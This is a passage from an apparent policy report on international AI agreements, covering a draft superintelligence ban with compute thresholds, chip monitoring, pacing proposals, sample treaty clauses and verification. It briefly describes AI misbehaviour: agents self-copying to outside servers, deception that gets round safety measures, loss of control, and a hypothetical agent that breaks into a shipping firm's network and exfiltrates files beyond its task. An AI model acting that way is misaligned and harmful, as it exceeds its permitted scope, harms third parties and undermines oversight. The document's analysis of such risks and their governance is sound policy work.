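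### The limits on training

Article I of the draft bans the development of superintelligence, which Article II defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not reasonably wait to see whether a model met that definition, so the draft treats any unauthorised AI development that breaks its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence.

Article IV sets these limits:

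- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no one may carry out the training run.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer needs approval first, and inspectors may monitor the run.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** the developer needs no approval.
- **Further training of an existing model:** no one may use more than 10²³ FLOP.

The ban begins at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's, and those laws only impose duties on developers. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would reach the ban's limit in about seven hours. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly three times that much compute, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Under the ban, they could keep running those models.

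Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose a low threshold to allow for error and for improvements in training methods.

A developer who wanted to train a model in the middle range would have to show all the code and data to a new international technical body and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could grant exceptions for safety tests, self-driving vehicles or medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

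### Chips and research

Limits on training do little if people can train models in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Article V applies to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and bring them into declared facilities, where international monitors could check their use. Governments would then update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to use them remotely.

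Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small, undeclared cluster could therefore break the lower limit quickly but would struggle to break the upper one.

Under Article VI, monitors would track new chips from the factory to a declared facility. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the council that runs the agreement could cap annual output.

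Article VIII restricts research that would make superintelligence easier to build or the agreement harder to enforce. The restriction covers better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for training across many unmonitored sites, and advances in AI chip design or manufacture. The technical body would decide which projects could continue under supervision and which had to stop. Governments could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish the prohibited work. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue.

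Article IX requires each country to set up an agency to penalise violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff.

### Who decides, who joins and what happens to outsiders

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Each could veto the technical body's decisions. The head of that body could change a compute threshold at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council could amend the treaty for all parties if its members agreed. Other governments could propose amendments, attend a review conference every three years and join some discussions by invitation.

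Any member could request an urgent inspection of a suspicious site. But the Council would have to approve it by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Each would then have to monitor the other with its own intelligence services, which the draft encourages them to use.

The draft is meant for worldwide membership because a halt by a few countries would not last. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere might need a couple of years to catch up. Taiwan is a special case because its chipmaker TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors used for AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it does for its nuclear facilities.

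Members could normally sell AI chips to one another but not to non-members. Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries. If a country seemed to be building superintelligence, members would try sanctions first. As a last resort, Article XII permits "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage and military strikes on data centres. The attacker would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had ended.

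A member could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

Members would promise not to retaliate against justified strikes, but non-members would not. A strike on a nuclear-armed non-member could start a war worse than most AI accidents. The threat of a strike would therefore be most believable against weak countries, which are also the least likely to build superintelligence.

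The commentary on the draft cites precedents for most of these powers.

| Provision | Main precedents cited |
|---|---|
| Ban on development (Article I) | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty; the ban on blinding laser weapons |
| Compute limits (Article IV) | 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons; 1922 Washington Naval Treaty |
| Chip registers and monitoring (Articles V–VII) | 1991 START I nuclear arms treaty; cameras and seals at nuclear facilities |
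| Research limits (Articles VIII and IX) | US Atomic Energy Act of 1946; voluntary limits on genetic engineering agreed at Asilomar in 1975 |
| Urgent inspections and disputes (Articles X and XI) | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Protective Actions (Article XII) | Sanctions, cyberattacks and air strikes against Iran's nuclear programme |
| Withdrawal (Article XV) | Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice |

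Scher and colleagues note that a precedent shows a mechanism is feasible but doesn't show that it would work for AI. They found no clear precedent for making a departing member give up its equipment.

### Red lines

A milder treaty would ban particular uses or abilities and leave most AI development alone. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people signed a Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. Scher and colleagues suggest something similar as a first stage towards their own treaty. The United States and China would declare certain uses of AI off limits and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, financial systems or elections.

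Governments could probably agree fastest to ban uses that they already condemn, such as making biological weapons. But such a ban restricts only what people do with a model, so it would not address the danger of a model that acts on its own. A ban on abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission, would address that danger. However, testers can find such an ability only after at least some of the training, when the dangerous model already exists. The draft treaty therefore limits compute.

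A treaty that sets a red line must also say what happens when it is crossed. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. For example, they could agree to treat any model caught copying itself to an outside server as a warning sign. Developers in both countries might then have to stop training larger models until investigators found the cause. Each government would still need to know that the other's developers had stopped.

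### Pacing by companies and governments

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive asked for AI development to slow down rather than stop (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer (recursive self-improvement), and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a badly behaved group of AI agents could do. He thought an extra year or two before models became critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it to make the models safer.

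The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training and safety work.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies can take the first step alone. Anthropic, for example, has let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices. Amodei noted that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Only governments can negotiate with China or make every company take part.

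Anthropic went further on 30 November, when it put off the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved staff into safety and security work. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. The company will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

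The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days. The gap suggests how much competition limits a company acting alone, though Anthropic may extend the wait. The rule also does not stop Anthropic from using its older models for research in the meantime.

A law could require competitors to wait just as long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) asked for American legislation that included risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause.

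Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports both of those positions but doubts Anthropic's wider strategy of leading the industry to raise its safety standards. To stay ahead, the company must keep building stronger models, which pushes its rivals to do the same. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), published when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, objected to letting the industry regulate itself. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts that Jacob Coxon, who had done training research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought neither company was acting responsibly. These objections are weaker against Amodei's proposed law, which would bind Anthropic too, than against voluntary pacing.

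Amodei still considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He believes companies can build advanced AI safely and authoritarian states must not build it first. Scher and colleagues think the safety problem could take decades to solve and that even a five-year pause might be too short. A year or two of slower development would be enough only if Amodei is right about how quickly safety research can progress.

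The two proposals also treat China differently. Amodei wants to slow down without giving up the American lead, and to keep export controls while negotiating. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will refuse any deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington should be ready to threaten China's trade to secure a mutual deal. The draft treaty gives up the American lead in developing new models, which makes it fairer to China but harder to sell in Washington.

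### Better methods and existing models

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year, the rate assumed in the earlier example of an outdated threshold. At that rate, after two years, a cluster of 16 H100s could match the ability that now takes it two years of training in only:

730 days ÷ 3² ≈ 81 days

After four years it would need about nine days. Nobody would routinely monitor so small a cluster.

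The draft's research limits are meant to stop this progress, and the technical body could lower the thresholds if some of it continued. But Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach unnoticed. By the estimate they cite, a single discovery, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

Existing models are now a more urgent problem. The draft restricts training but mostly lets people keep running the models they have. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that those models were not obviously capable of research that would bring superintelligence much closer. In November 2026, according to The Straits Times, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A treaty signed now would probably also have to control the work that existing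 models do, and Scher and colleagues expected such controls to require more intrusive checks.

### The costs of a research ban

A long halt would also delay benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The draft protects medical research, but a better general method for training models could help both a drug company and someone trying to build superintelligence. The technical body would have to ban some useful work or allow some dangerous work.

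Limits on teaching and publishing would face legal challenges too. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret by default since 1946, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates the right to free speech.

AI Futures' *AI 2040* takes nearly the opposite approach to research. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Governments can then see what every developer is doing, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Openness would make secret projects less attractive and avoid censoring researchers. It would also give useful methods to anyone with hidden chips, so the deal would depend even more on finding those chips.

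A halt could slow safety research if scientists had only weak models to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 for this reason, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The draft would leave these models available for study.

### Power over the agreement

An organisation that can shut down data centres and question researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the present course more dangerous, because a successful company could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They propose limiting abuse by defining the powers narrowly and making their use more transparent.

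Their comparison is with an uncontrolled race. A treaty based on red lines or a slowdown might avoid both dangers if it worked. The draft also has no independent court. Its Executive Council would review Protective Actions, but the council's decisions normally need consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a ruling against itself.

### A ban on catching up

India could see the draft as a permanent ban on catching up. The training limits would apply equally to the United States and China, but their companies would keep the powerful models they had already built. An Indian developer would need permission from American and Chinese inspectors to train a model with more than 10²² FLOP, about one three-hundredth of the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. India would be unlikely to welcome a Chinese veto over its laboratories. It has long refused to join the Non-Proliferation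 Treaty, which also gives a few countries special status.

The draft has no end date, but Scher and colleagues do not intend the restrictions to be permanent. They suggest lifting the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of success over several years and governments can control misuse. The Council would decide when these conditions were met, and two members with strong models of their own might be slow to agree.

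More countries could join the Council, especially those with influence over AI development. The EU has a good claim, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. India has less to bargain with. Without a seat on the Council, it might still join the treaty to keep its supply of chips, but on terms it would have little power to change.

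## What a text acceptable to all four would have to contain

The United States, the EU, China and India have no common draft to negotiate, but their policies overlap. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes a report in which the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, found that all four are increasingly taking "complementary approaches" to the most severe risks. A treaty would still have to set a single definition for terms that the four use differently, such as "safety" and "incident".

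The sample wordings below illustrate the choices negotiators would face; no government has proposed them. Unless a source is named, the objections and compromises are inferences from each party's laws and public statements.

### Scope and the military exemption

The scope clause decides which activities all the other clauses cover. It could take three forms, from weak to strong:

- "This agreement does not apply to activities that protect a party's national security."
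- "This agreement applies to all covered models except those that a party's armed forces or intelligence services use exclusively for national security."
- "This agreement applies to all covered models, whoever builds or uses them."

The Council of Europe's convention uses the weak form of the exemption. According to Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), the exemption applies whatever type of organisation carries out the activity, so it can exempt a private company working for a defence ministry. The AI Act's exemption is stricter because it includes the word "exclusively". Under that wording, a model sold to both banks and an army would still be subject to the rules.

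The United States, China and India would all refuse to open their military models to rivals. The EU could not easily agree to it either, because its founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, according to EU Monitor, a website on EU legislation.

The middle wording is the most likely compromise. Trager, Harack and colleagues also leave out AI that states build for sensitive purposes in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector, and military arms control to take longer. The weakness is that a government could move a dangerous project from a company into a ministry. Accidents with military AI would need a separate channel. The United States and China agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set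 up a new AI safety channel* (2026), but that work does not include the EU or India.

To keep political content out, the clause should also list the dangers it covers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control.

### Covered models and the threshold

Negotiators then have to say which models the duties apply to. A weak clause would let each party identify its own most capable models, so a party could decide it had none. A stronger clause would cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The strongest would also cover any model in which an international committee found a listed dangerous ability, however little compute its developer had used.

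The compute threshold may be easier to settle than the committee's powers. The GCSP essay suggests a band of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. It reports that South Korea's rules and a Chinese standards committee's framework both use a marker near 10²⁶, and that a draft bill in the US House would use a similar one. The EU could accept 10²⁶ in the treaty and keep its lower threshold in its own law.

The United States and China would resist letting a foreign committee designate their companies' models. As a compromise, each home government could make that decision for its own companies, but if another party asked it to examine a model, it would have to give a reasoned answer within 30 days.

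The clause also needs a rule for counting operations, because chips can do the same work with lower-precision numbers. Scher and colleagues count either the total operations or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Their definition of training also includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer could not avoid the rule by calling most of the work something other than training.

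Any fixed threshold will become outdated. In 2023 Trager and colleagues suggested licensing models above 10²⁴ FLOP, but three years later the lower end of the range in the GCSP essay was 100 times higher. To prevent a single veto from freezing the threshold, the treaty could lower it by two-thirds each year unless the parties chose another number. This rate is in line with the earlier estimate of how quickly methods improve. The threshold would fall from 10²⁶ to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, close to the EU's present threshold.

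India would object that its own developers would soon be covered. A short screening test could help by limiting the full duties to models that showed a listed ability.

### Pre-deployment testing

The main choice is between encouraging tests, ensuring them and requiring approval:

- "Parties shall encourage developers to test covered models before release."
- "Each party shall ensure that independent evaluators have tested each covered model for the listed dangers before its release."
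- "No party shall permit the release of a covered model until its national testing body has approved the model and sent the results to the other parties."

Washington would reject the approval requirement. Trump's executive order of June 2026 concentrates on cybersecurity and rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to the GCSP essay. China already clears chatbots before launch, so it would object less to approval than to sending test results abroad, which could reveal the strengths of its best models. India would need help to build a testing body.

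The middle wording leaves the method to each government. The United States could rely on the Commerce Department's voluntary agreements as long as every frontier developer took part. If one refused, the country would be in breach unless Congress had given the government power to require participation.

Testers also need the power to act on a bad result. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found evaluation bodies in eleven of the twenty jurisdictions, but only the EU's AI Office could act on its results.

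The parties could exchange a short notice instead of full test results. It would state which dangers were tested, how much time the evaluators had, how independent they were of the developer, and whether any result delayed the release. The wording "before release" leaves out models that a company uses only internally. "Before release or sustained internal use" would include them, though a foreign government would find it much harder to notice a breach involving internal use.

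### Published safety plans

A published plan lets outsiders compare what a developer does with what it promised. The parties could encourage such plans, require developers to publish and follow them, or have a regulator approve each plan and audit it every year.

California's law resembles the middle option. The Trump administration would probably oppose writing it into a treaty, because it wants to override such state laws. But several American developers publish plans anyway, so the clause would require little more of them. Chinese officials might be more worried about plans that exposed weaknesses in a model's defences.

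Publishing a summary and giving the full plan only to the national regulator would meet that concern. Because a company could otherwise comply with a page of general intentions, the treaty should require the summary to state which dangers the company tests for, which results would make it delay a release, and who in the company can order the delay.

### Incident notification

Governments need a warning early enough to protect their own networks. The GCSP essay offers a starting list of what to report:

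- theft of a model's parameters
- autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm
- failures of safeguards against biological misuse
- deception that gets round safety measures
- behaviour outside intended limits
- significant loss of control

"Behaviour outside intended limits" is too broad for an alert channel, since it could include any chatbot that ignored its instructions. The clause on theft would need an exception, because the victim's government might otherwise have to warn the government it suspected of ordering the theft.

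A weak clause on reporting incidents would ask parties to "endeavour to inform one another". A stronger one would require them to warn every party whose people or networks were in danger. The strongest would require them to report every incident, with technical records, to an international secretariat. The United States and China would withhold the records, which could expose trade secrets and security flaws. The EU and India would gain most from the right to a warning, because the bilateral channel does not give them one.

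Deadlines depend on when the clock starts. If a treaty gave governments 72 hours from the time they learned of an incident, a California developer could first use the 15 days that state law normally allows:

15 days + 3 days = 18 days

An AI agent could do a lot of damage in that time, so the clause should set a deadline for the developer too, for example 24 hours to tell its government and another 24 for that government to warn the others. The warning would cover only what a defender needs, such as the type of attack, the systems at risk and how to block it. A fuller report could follow within 30 days. Recipients could promise to keep warnings confidential and not to use them as grounds for sanctions.

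### Protection of model weights

Someone who copies a model's weights (its parameters) can run the model without its developer's safeguards. A treaty could encourage developers to protect weights, require them to meet a security standard, or ban anyone from releasing the weights of the most capable models.

China and India would object to a general ban on open-weight releases. Such releases have won Chinese developers users around the world, and they let India run and adapt models without asking a foreign supplier. The United States would want the clause to cover distillation too, although distillation doesn't require access to the weights. China would be unlikely to accept a clause that implied the American accusations were true.

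The four could probably agree to protect weights that developers choose to keep secret. A ban on releasing weights could then apply to a much smaller group of models, those that evaluators had found able to give serious help with biological or chemical weapons. Even this would be difficult, because a government would have to accept another country's test result as a reason to stop its own company from releasing a model.

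### Labelling of AI output

The parties could encourage labels on AI-generated media, require a hidden mark in a common format, or require both the hidden mark and visible labels and make platforms check for them.

China already has most of the strong version in place, but an American government would face free speech objections if it forced people to label satire or political videos. The hidden mark is the easier compromise, and each country could decide what viewers see. The clause should say that the mark identifies the AI service and not the user, because a government could otherwise use it to trace critics.

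### Technical standards

A technical standard is a published specification that companies follow by choice, unless a law or contract requires it. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Its members are national standards organisations, including those of the United States, China, India and several EU countries.

A member proposes a standard, experts, many of them from companies, write a draft, and the members comment on successive versions. A draft international standard passes if two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. The process often takes about three years.

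European *harmonised standards* have more legal weight. The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard to support a particular law. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal duty. The European bodies can also adopt an ISO/IEC text, which gives the other three parties some influence over the technical side of European rules.

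Standards may be easier to agree on than law because they can separate measurement from policy. Two governments can count FLOP the same way, or run the same cyberattack test, and still disagree about which result should stop a release. Their experts already meet, and no parliament has to ratify a standard. Companies also have a commercial reason to help. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that certified systems can enter foreign markets more easily and avoid repeated compliance costs.

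The drawback is speed, because if AI agents' capacity doubles every four to seven months, it will double between five and nine times in three years. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that an international body work with faster expert groups. Existing standards can also miss the main dangers. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI, so an auditor could confirm that a company had a good procedure for assessing risks without learning whether its model could help someone make a pathogen.

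The treaty could call for parties to "take account of" international standards, to use them as the basis for national rules, or to adopt a fixed list within a year. The United States and India would probably resist a fixed list. A more acceptable plan would have national testing institutes agree on temporary methods within months, while ISO and IEC worked on permanent ones.

### Mutual recognition of tests

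*Mutual recognition* means that one party accepts another's tests or certificates, so developers don't have to repeat the same test in each market. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) describes a three-layer system in which regulation sets the legal minimum, standards turn it into technical requirements, and independent certifiers check whether a company meets them. In June 2026 Connecticut enacted a pilot scheme of this kind, in which independent organisations assess AI systems against goals set by the state.

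Someone also has to check the certifiers. In other industries, national accreditation bodies do this, and the international networks IAF and ILAC help those bodies accept one another's work. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* proposes extending these networks to AI.

A weak clause would commit the parties to work towards recognising each other's test reports. A stronger one would make each party accept the others' reports but leave it free to refuse the model. The strongest would allow any model certified by one party to be sold in all four markets. The EU would not give up its power to restrict an unsafe model, China would keep its political content checks, and American officials would doubt a Chinese laboratory's report on a Chinese model.

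The middle version could work if it began with a few tests that the recipient could repeat. Regulators would also need ways to question a report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares states partly on whether they conduct joint investigations, make decisions about foreign AI providers and review cross-border AI services. The Council of Europe's convention offers no model here because, according to its *Explanatory Report* (2024), it does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI.

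### International certification of regulators

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, not companies or individual models. It would check whether a country had put the international standards into law and could reliably enforce them. National regulators would still license developers and large data centres and deal directly with the companies, so foreign inspectors would have less chance to learn a developer's secrets.

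Access to markets would give countries an incentive to get certified. Certified countries could refuse goods that relied on AI from an uncertified country, and could also stop selling it advanced chips. Aviation safety and anti-money-laundering rules already work partly this way. In a stricter version, a country would have to adopt these trade restrictions itself to earn a certificate. Enforcement would then happen by default, without governments having to agree on each punishment. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a key market left, others might follow and the stricter system could collapse.

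The incentive is strong for a small country that exports software but weaker for the United States, which has a huge market of its own and makes models its customers would miss. The import rule would also be hard to apply, since it could cover a car whose engineers had used an uncertified model.

Certification would also be awkward for the four themselves. The United States and India have no national law on frontier models that an assessor could certify. China has a regulator with wide powers, but its mandatory tests concentrate on content. Only the EU is close to qualifying. Chinese leaders might accept an assessment in exchange for advanced chips, but Washington would be unlikely to offer them.

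A milder penalty could make the proposal more realistic. If an assessment found that a country's regulator was failing, the others would stop relying on its test reports and would test that country's models themselves. Trade would continue, but developers from that country would face delays and extra costs, which would give them a reason to lobby for a better regulator.

### Human control of grave decisions

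This clause is meant to stop an AI system from starting a war or causing some other disaster before a person can intervene. Three wordings show how far apart the positions could be:

- "The parties affirm that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons."
- "No party shall let an AI system begin a major military operation without a human decision."
- "A named officer shall approve each use of lethal force by an AI system."

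The weak version repeats what the United States and China said in 2024. The middle version is close to the Shenzhen understanding as Bessent described it, but negotiators would have to define "major". All three nuclear-armed parties would resist a requirement for human approval of each use of force, because it would rule out some automatic defences against missiles. The EU would again have to leave any military promise to its member states.

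A promise about military AI also conflicts with a scope clause that exempts armed forces. The simplest solution is a separate political commitment on nuclear weapons, which India and France could join. The treaty itself could cover grave civilian decisions, such as cutting power to a city.

Compliance with a ban of this kind is hard to check. In one group of the jurisdictions covered by *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 27 of the 39 absolute prohibitions on AI uses did not specify how a breach would be detected.

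### Access, computing power and training

India would want something in return for accepting testing duties. A weak clause would offer courses and exchanges of experts. A stronger one would fund shared computing power and require notice before a supplier withdrew a model. The strongest would guarantee access to frontier models and advanced chips.

The United States would reject a guarantee of access to better chips because it would overturn US policy on sales to China. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced one China could buy with a licence, according to AsiaOne. China would support a rule against withholding technology because it would overturn the same policy.

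In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) propose separate protocols on access and on sharing the benefits of AI. They argue that governments will more readily promise to share wealth before anyone has earned it. They also note that only 37% of people in Africa used the internet, compared with up to 91% in Europe, so computing power alone would not bring AI to everyone.

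A compromise could fund training, a national testing body and time on computers that stayed in the supplier's country. Trager and colleagues suggest that the international organisation could monitor companies on behalf of countries without the staff to do so. India would also get notice and be consulted before losing access, except in an emergency. The text should define recipients by income per person rather than as developing countries, because China describes itself as one and American legislators would be unlikely to pay for Chinese computing power.

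### Secretariat and voting

Someone has to circulate warnings, keep the annexes and arrange meetings. The four could rotate these tasks among themselves, create a small permanent secretariat, or build an agency with inspectors.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for the strongest option. It has 178 member states and a 35-member board. It can inspect nuclear sites but cannot punish a country. Its board refers serious cases to the UN Security Council, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). If an AI agency did the same, the United States or China could veto action by the Council.

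Trager and colleagues list three ways to give powerful states more influence: weighted votes, permanent seats and consensus. If votes were weighted by the size of each member's economy, the United States and the EU together would have about two-thirds of them and India about a twentieth, so China and India would refuse. Permanent seats matter little with only four members but would become valuable if others joined.

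A consensus rule would be the easiest for the four parties to accept, but also the most likely to cause deadlock. They could require consensus only for new duties and let three of the four change a test method or threshold. A party that lost the vote could opt out, but the others could then stop accepting its test reports. Each government would keep its right to refuse a change but have a reason to adopt it.

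### Entry into force, suspension and withdrawal

A treaty could enter into force after two ratifications, after three, or only after all four. If two were enough, the EU and India could bring it into force without the United States or China. Requiring all four would let any one of them block it. A sensible compromise would require three ratifications, including those of the United States and China.

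The text would need rules on withdrawal. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party to a treaty with no exit clause generally cannot withdraw on its own, unless the parties intended to allow it or the treaty's nature implies such a right. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier treaties on arms and the environment and found none that named conditions for ending the whole agreement. These treaties mainly regulated how a single state could leave.

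Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal for a treaty that caps training compute, because an outsider might start building a data centre large enough to match the members, who should be free to respond before it is ready. The fastest construction of such a site so far took about four months. This notice period would be short by general practice, since only about 28% of agreements in a sample of 86 had shorter ones.

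An agreement on tests and warnings would slow its members much less than a cap would, so they could safely promise longer notice of withdrawal. Six months might suit all four. The duty to warn could continue for a year after a party left, because models released under the treaty would still be in use. A suspension clause could let a party stop accepting another's tests after a serious breach while the two kept warning each other.

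Finke also prefers an initial fixed period, during which a new organisation works out when to relax the limits. For a four-party treaty, a five-year term with a vote on renewal could reassure governments that fear a permanent commitment. China and the United States would still want to be able to leave at any time. Some treaties allow withdrawal only after "extraordinary events", but parties can disagree about whether a withdrawal was legitimate, as they did when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

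### What the four might accept now

At first, the four could probably adopt even the easier terms only as a political commitment, because the Trump administration opposes global regulation. The table covers the content of these terms.

| Subject | Terms all four might accept now | Terms that would divide them |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Civilian models; a short list of dangers | Military models; political content |
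| Covered models | A threshold near 10²⁶ FLOP | Designation by an international committee |
| Testing | Exchange of methods and short notices | Government approval; sharing of full results |
| Safety plans | Encouragement to publish a summary | Mandatory plans; approval and audits |
| Incidents | Confidential warnings to parties in danger | Technical records; reports on military systems |
| Model weights | Security guidance for closed models | Limits on open-weight releases; a ban on distillation |
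| Labelling | Work on a common hidden mark | Visible labels; checks by platforms |
| Standards | Joint work through ISO and IEC | Automatic recognition; certification of regulators |
| Human control | A statement on nuclear weapons | Rules for other military operations |
| Access | Training and help with testing | Guaranteed models or chips |
| Institutions | A small secretariat and consensus | Majority votes; inspectors |
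| Duration | Regular review and freedom to leave | Duties that continue after withdrawal |

The subjects are linked. India would have more reason to accept testing if it received help to carry it out, and the EU would have more reason to accept a high threshold if it could keep its own. Negotiators could also put the easier terms in a framework convention and leave the others to protocols. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest that a small group could adopt a safety protocol first, provided it eventually applied to everyone.

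### One model in four markets

Suppose the compromise version of every clause is in force, and on 1 March an American company finishes a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model is above the threshold, so independent evaluators test it for the three listed dangers. They find that it can break into a medium-sized company's network without help. The developer adds safeguards, and the evaluators test it again.

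On 10 April an accredited American laboratory certifies that it has carried out the agreed tests. The US government notifies the other parties that one result delayed the release, but does not describe the attack.

The model goes on sale in the United States on 20 April. The EU's AI Office accepts the laboratory's report instead of repeating the tests, but still receives the developer's own safety report and can ask for more. India's testing body accepts the laboratory's report too, and checks for itself whether the safeguards work in Hindi and Tamil. Sales begin in the EU and India in May. In China the report covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but the internet regulator still has to assess the model's political content. The company has to decide whether to train the model to refuse more questions, so the Chinese release could come months later or never.

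At 9 a.m. Washington time on 6 July, the company discovers that an agent has broken into a shipping firm in Shanghai and copied some of the firm's files to a server in Rotterdam. A customer in Bengaluru had asked the agent to look for flaws in the customer's own software. The company must tell the US government by 9 a.m. on 7 July, and the government must warn China, India and the EU by 9 a.m. on 8 July. It must warn China even if the model was never on sale there.

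Under the rules of December 2026, the company might not have had to tell any American authority, and China would have depended on Washington's willingness to use the new channel.

The warning identifies the flaw that the agent exploited and explains how to block it. The company switches off the agent feature everywhere, and each government may still restrict the model further. The fuller report arrives in early August and shows that the evaluators had watched agents work for only a few hours, while this one had run for three days. The parties vote three to one to change the test method, and similar models have to pass the longer test.

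The consequences would be more serious if American officials had known about the weakness and ignored it. The other parties could then stop relying on American test reports until an assessment showed that the regulator had improved. The original proposal by Trager and colleagues would also have let them block American AI products, but European and Indian customers would probably not want their governments to do this.

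None of these clauses would compensate the shipping firm. It would have to sue the developer or the customer, perhaps in an American or Indian court. Cass-Beggs and colleagues suggest a body to settle disputes, but the United States and China would probably not let it rule on such a claim.

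## Whether compliance could be checked

Governments could check some of these promises almost at once and others only after years of technical work. A very large training run is the easiest violation to detect because it needs tens of thousands of chips and enough electricity to power them. A skipped test, an unreported accident or a model running secretly on a few machines leaves much less evidence for outsiders to find.

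### What there is to check

Compliance with an agreement like the one sketched above would depend on whether anyone had trained a model above the threshold, whether evaluators had tested it, whether the model on sale was the one they tested, and whether a government had reported an incident it knew about.

It is easier to show that something happened than that it did not. A developer that says it tested a model can produce the records. To show that the developer did not train a larger model in secret, its government would have to account for nearly all the chips that could have done the work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, divide that task into four checks:

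- The work that developers declare took place as they describe it.
- That work complied with the rules.
- Known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- No one has a large hidden data centre.

A cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect, so the overall chance of catching one is roughly the chance of detecting that violation. Suppose inspectors would spot a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 30% of the time. A cheater would build the hidden data centre, and the other checks would add little.

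### The size of a training run

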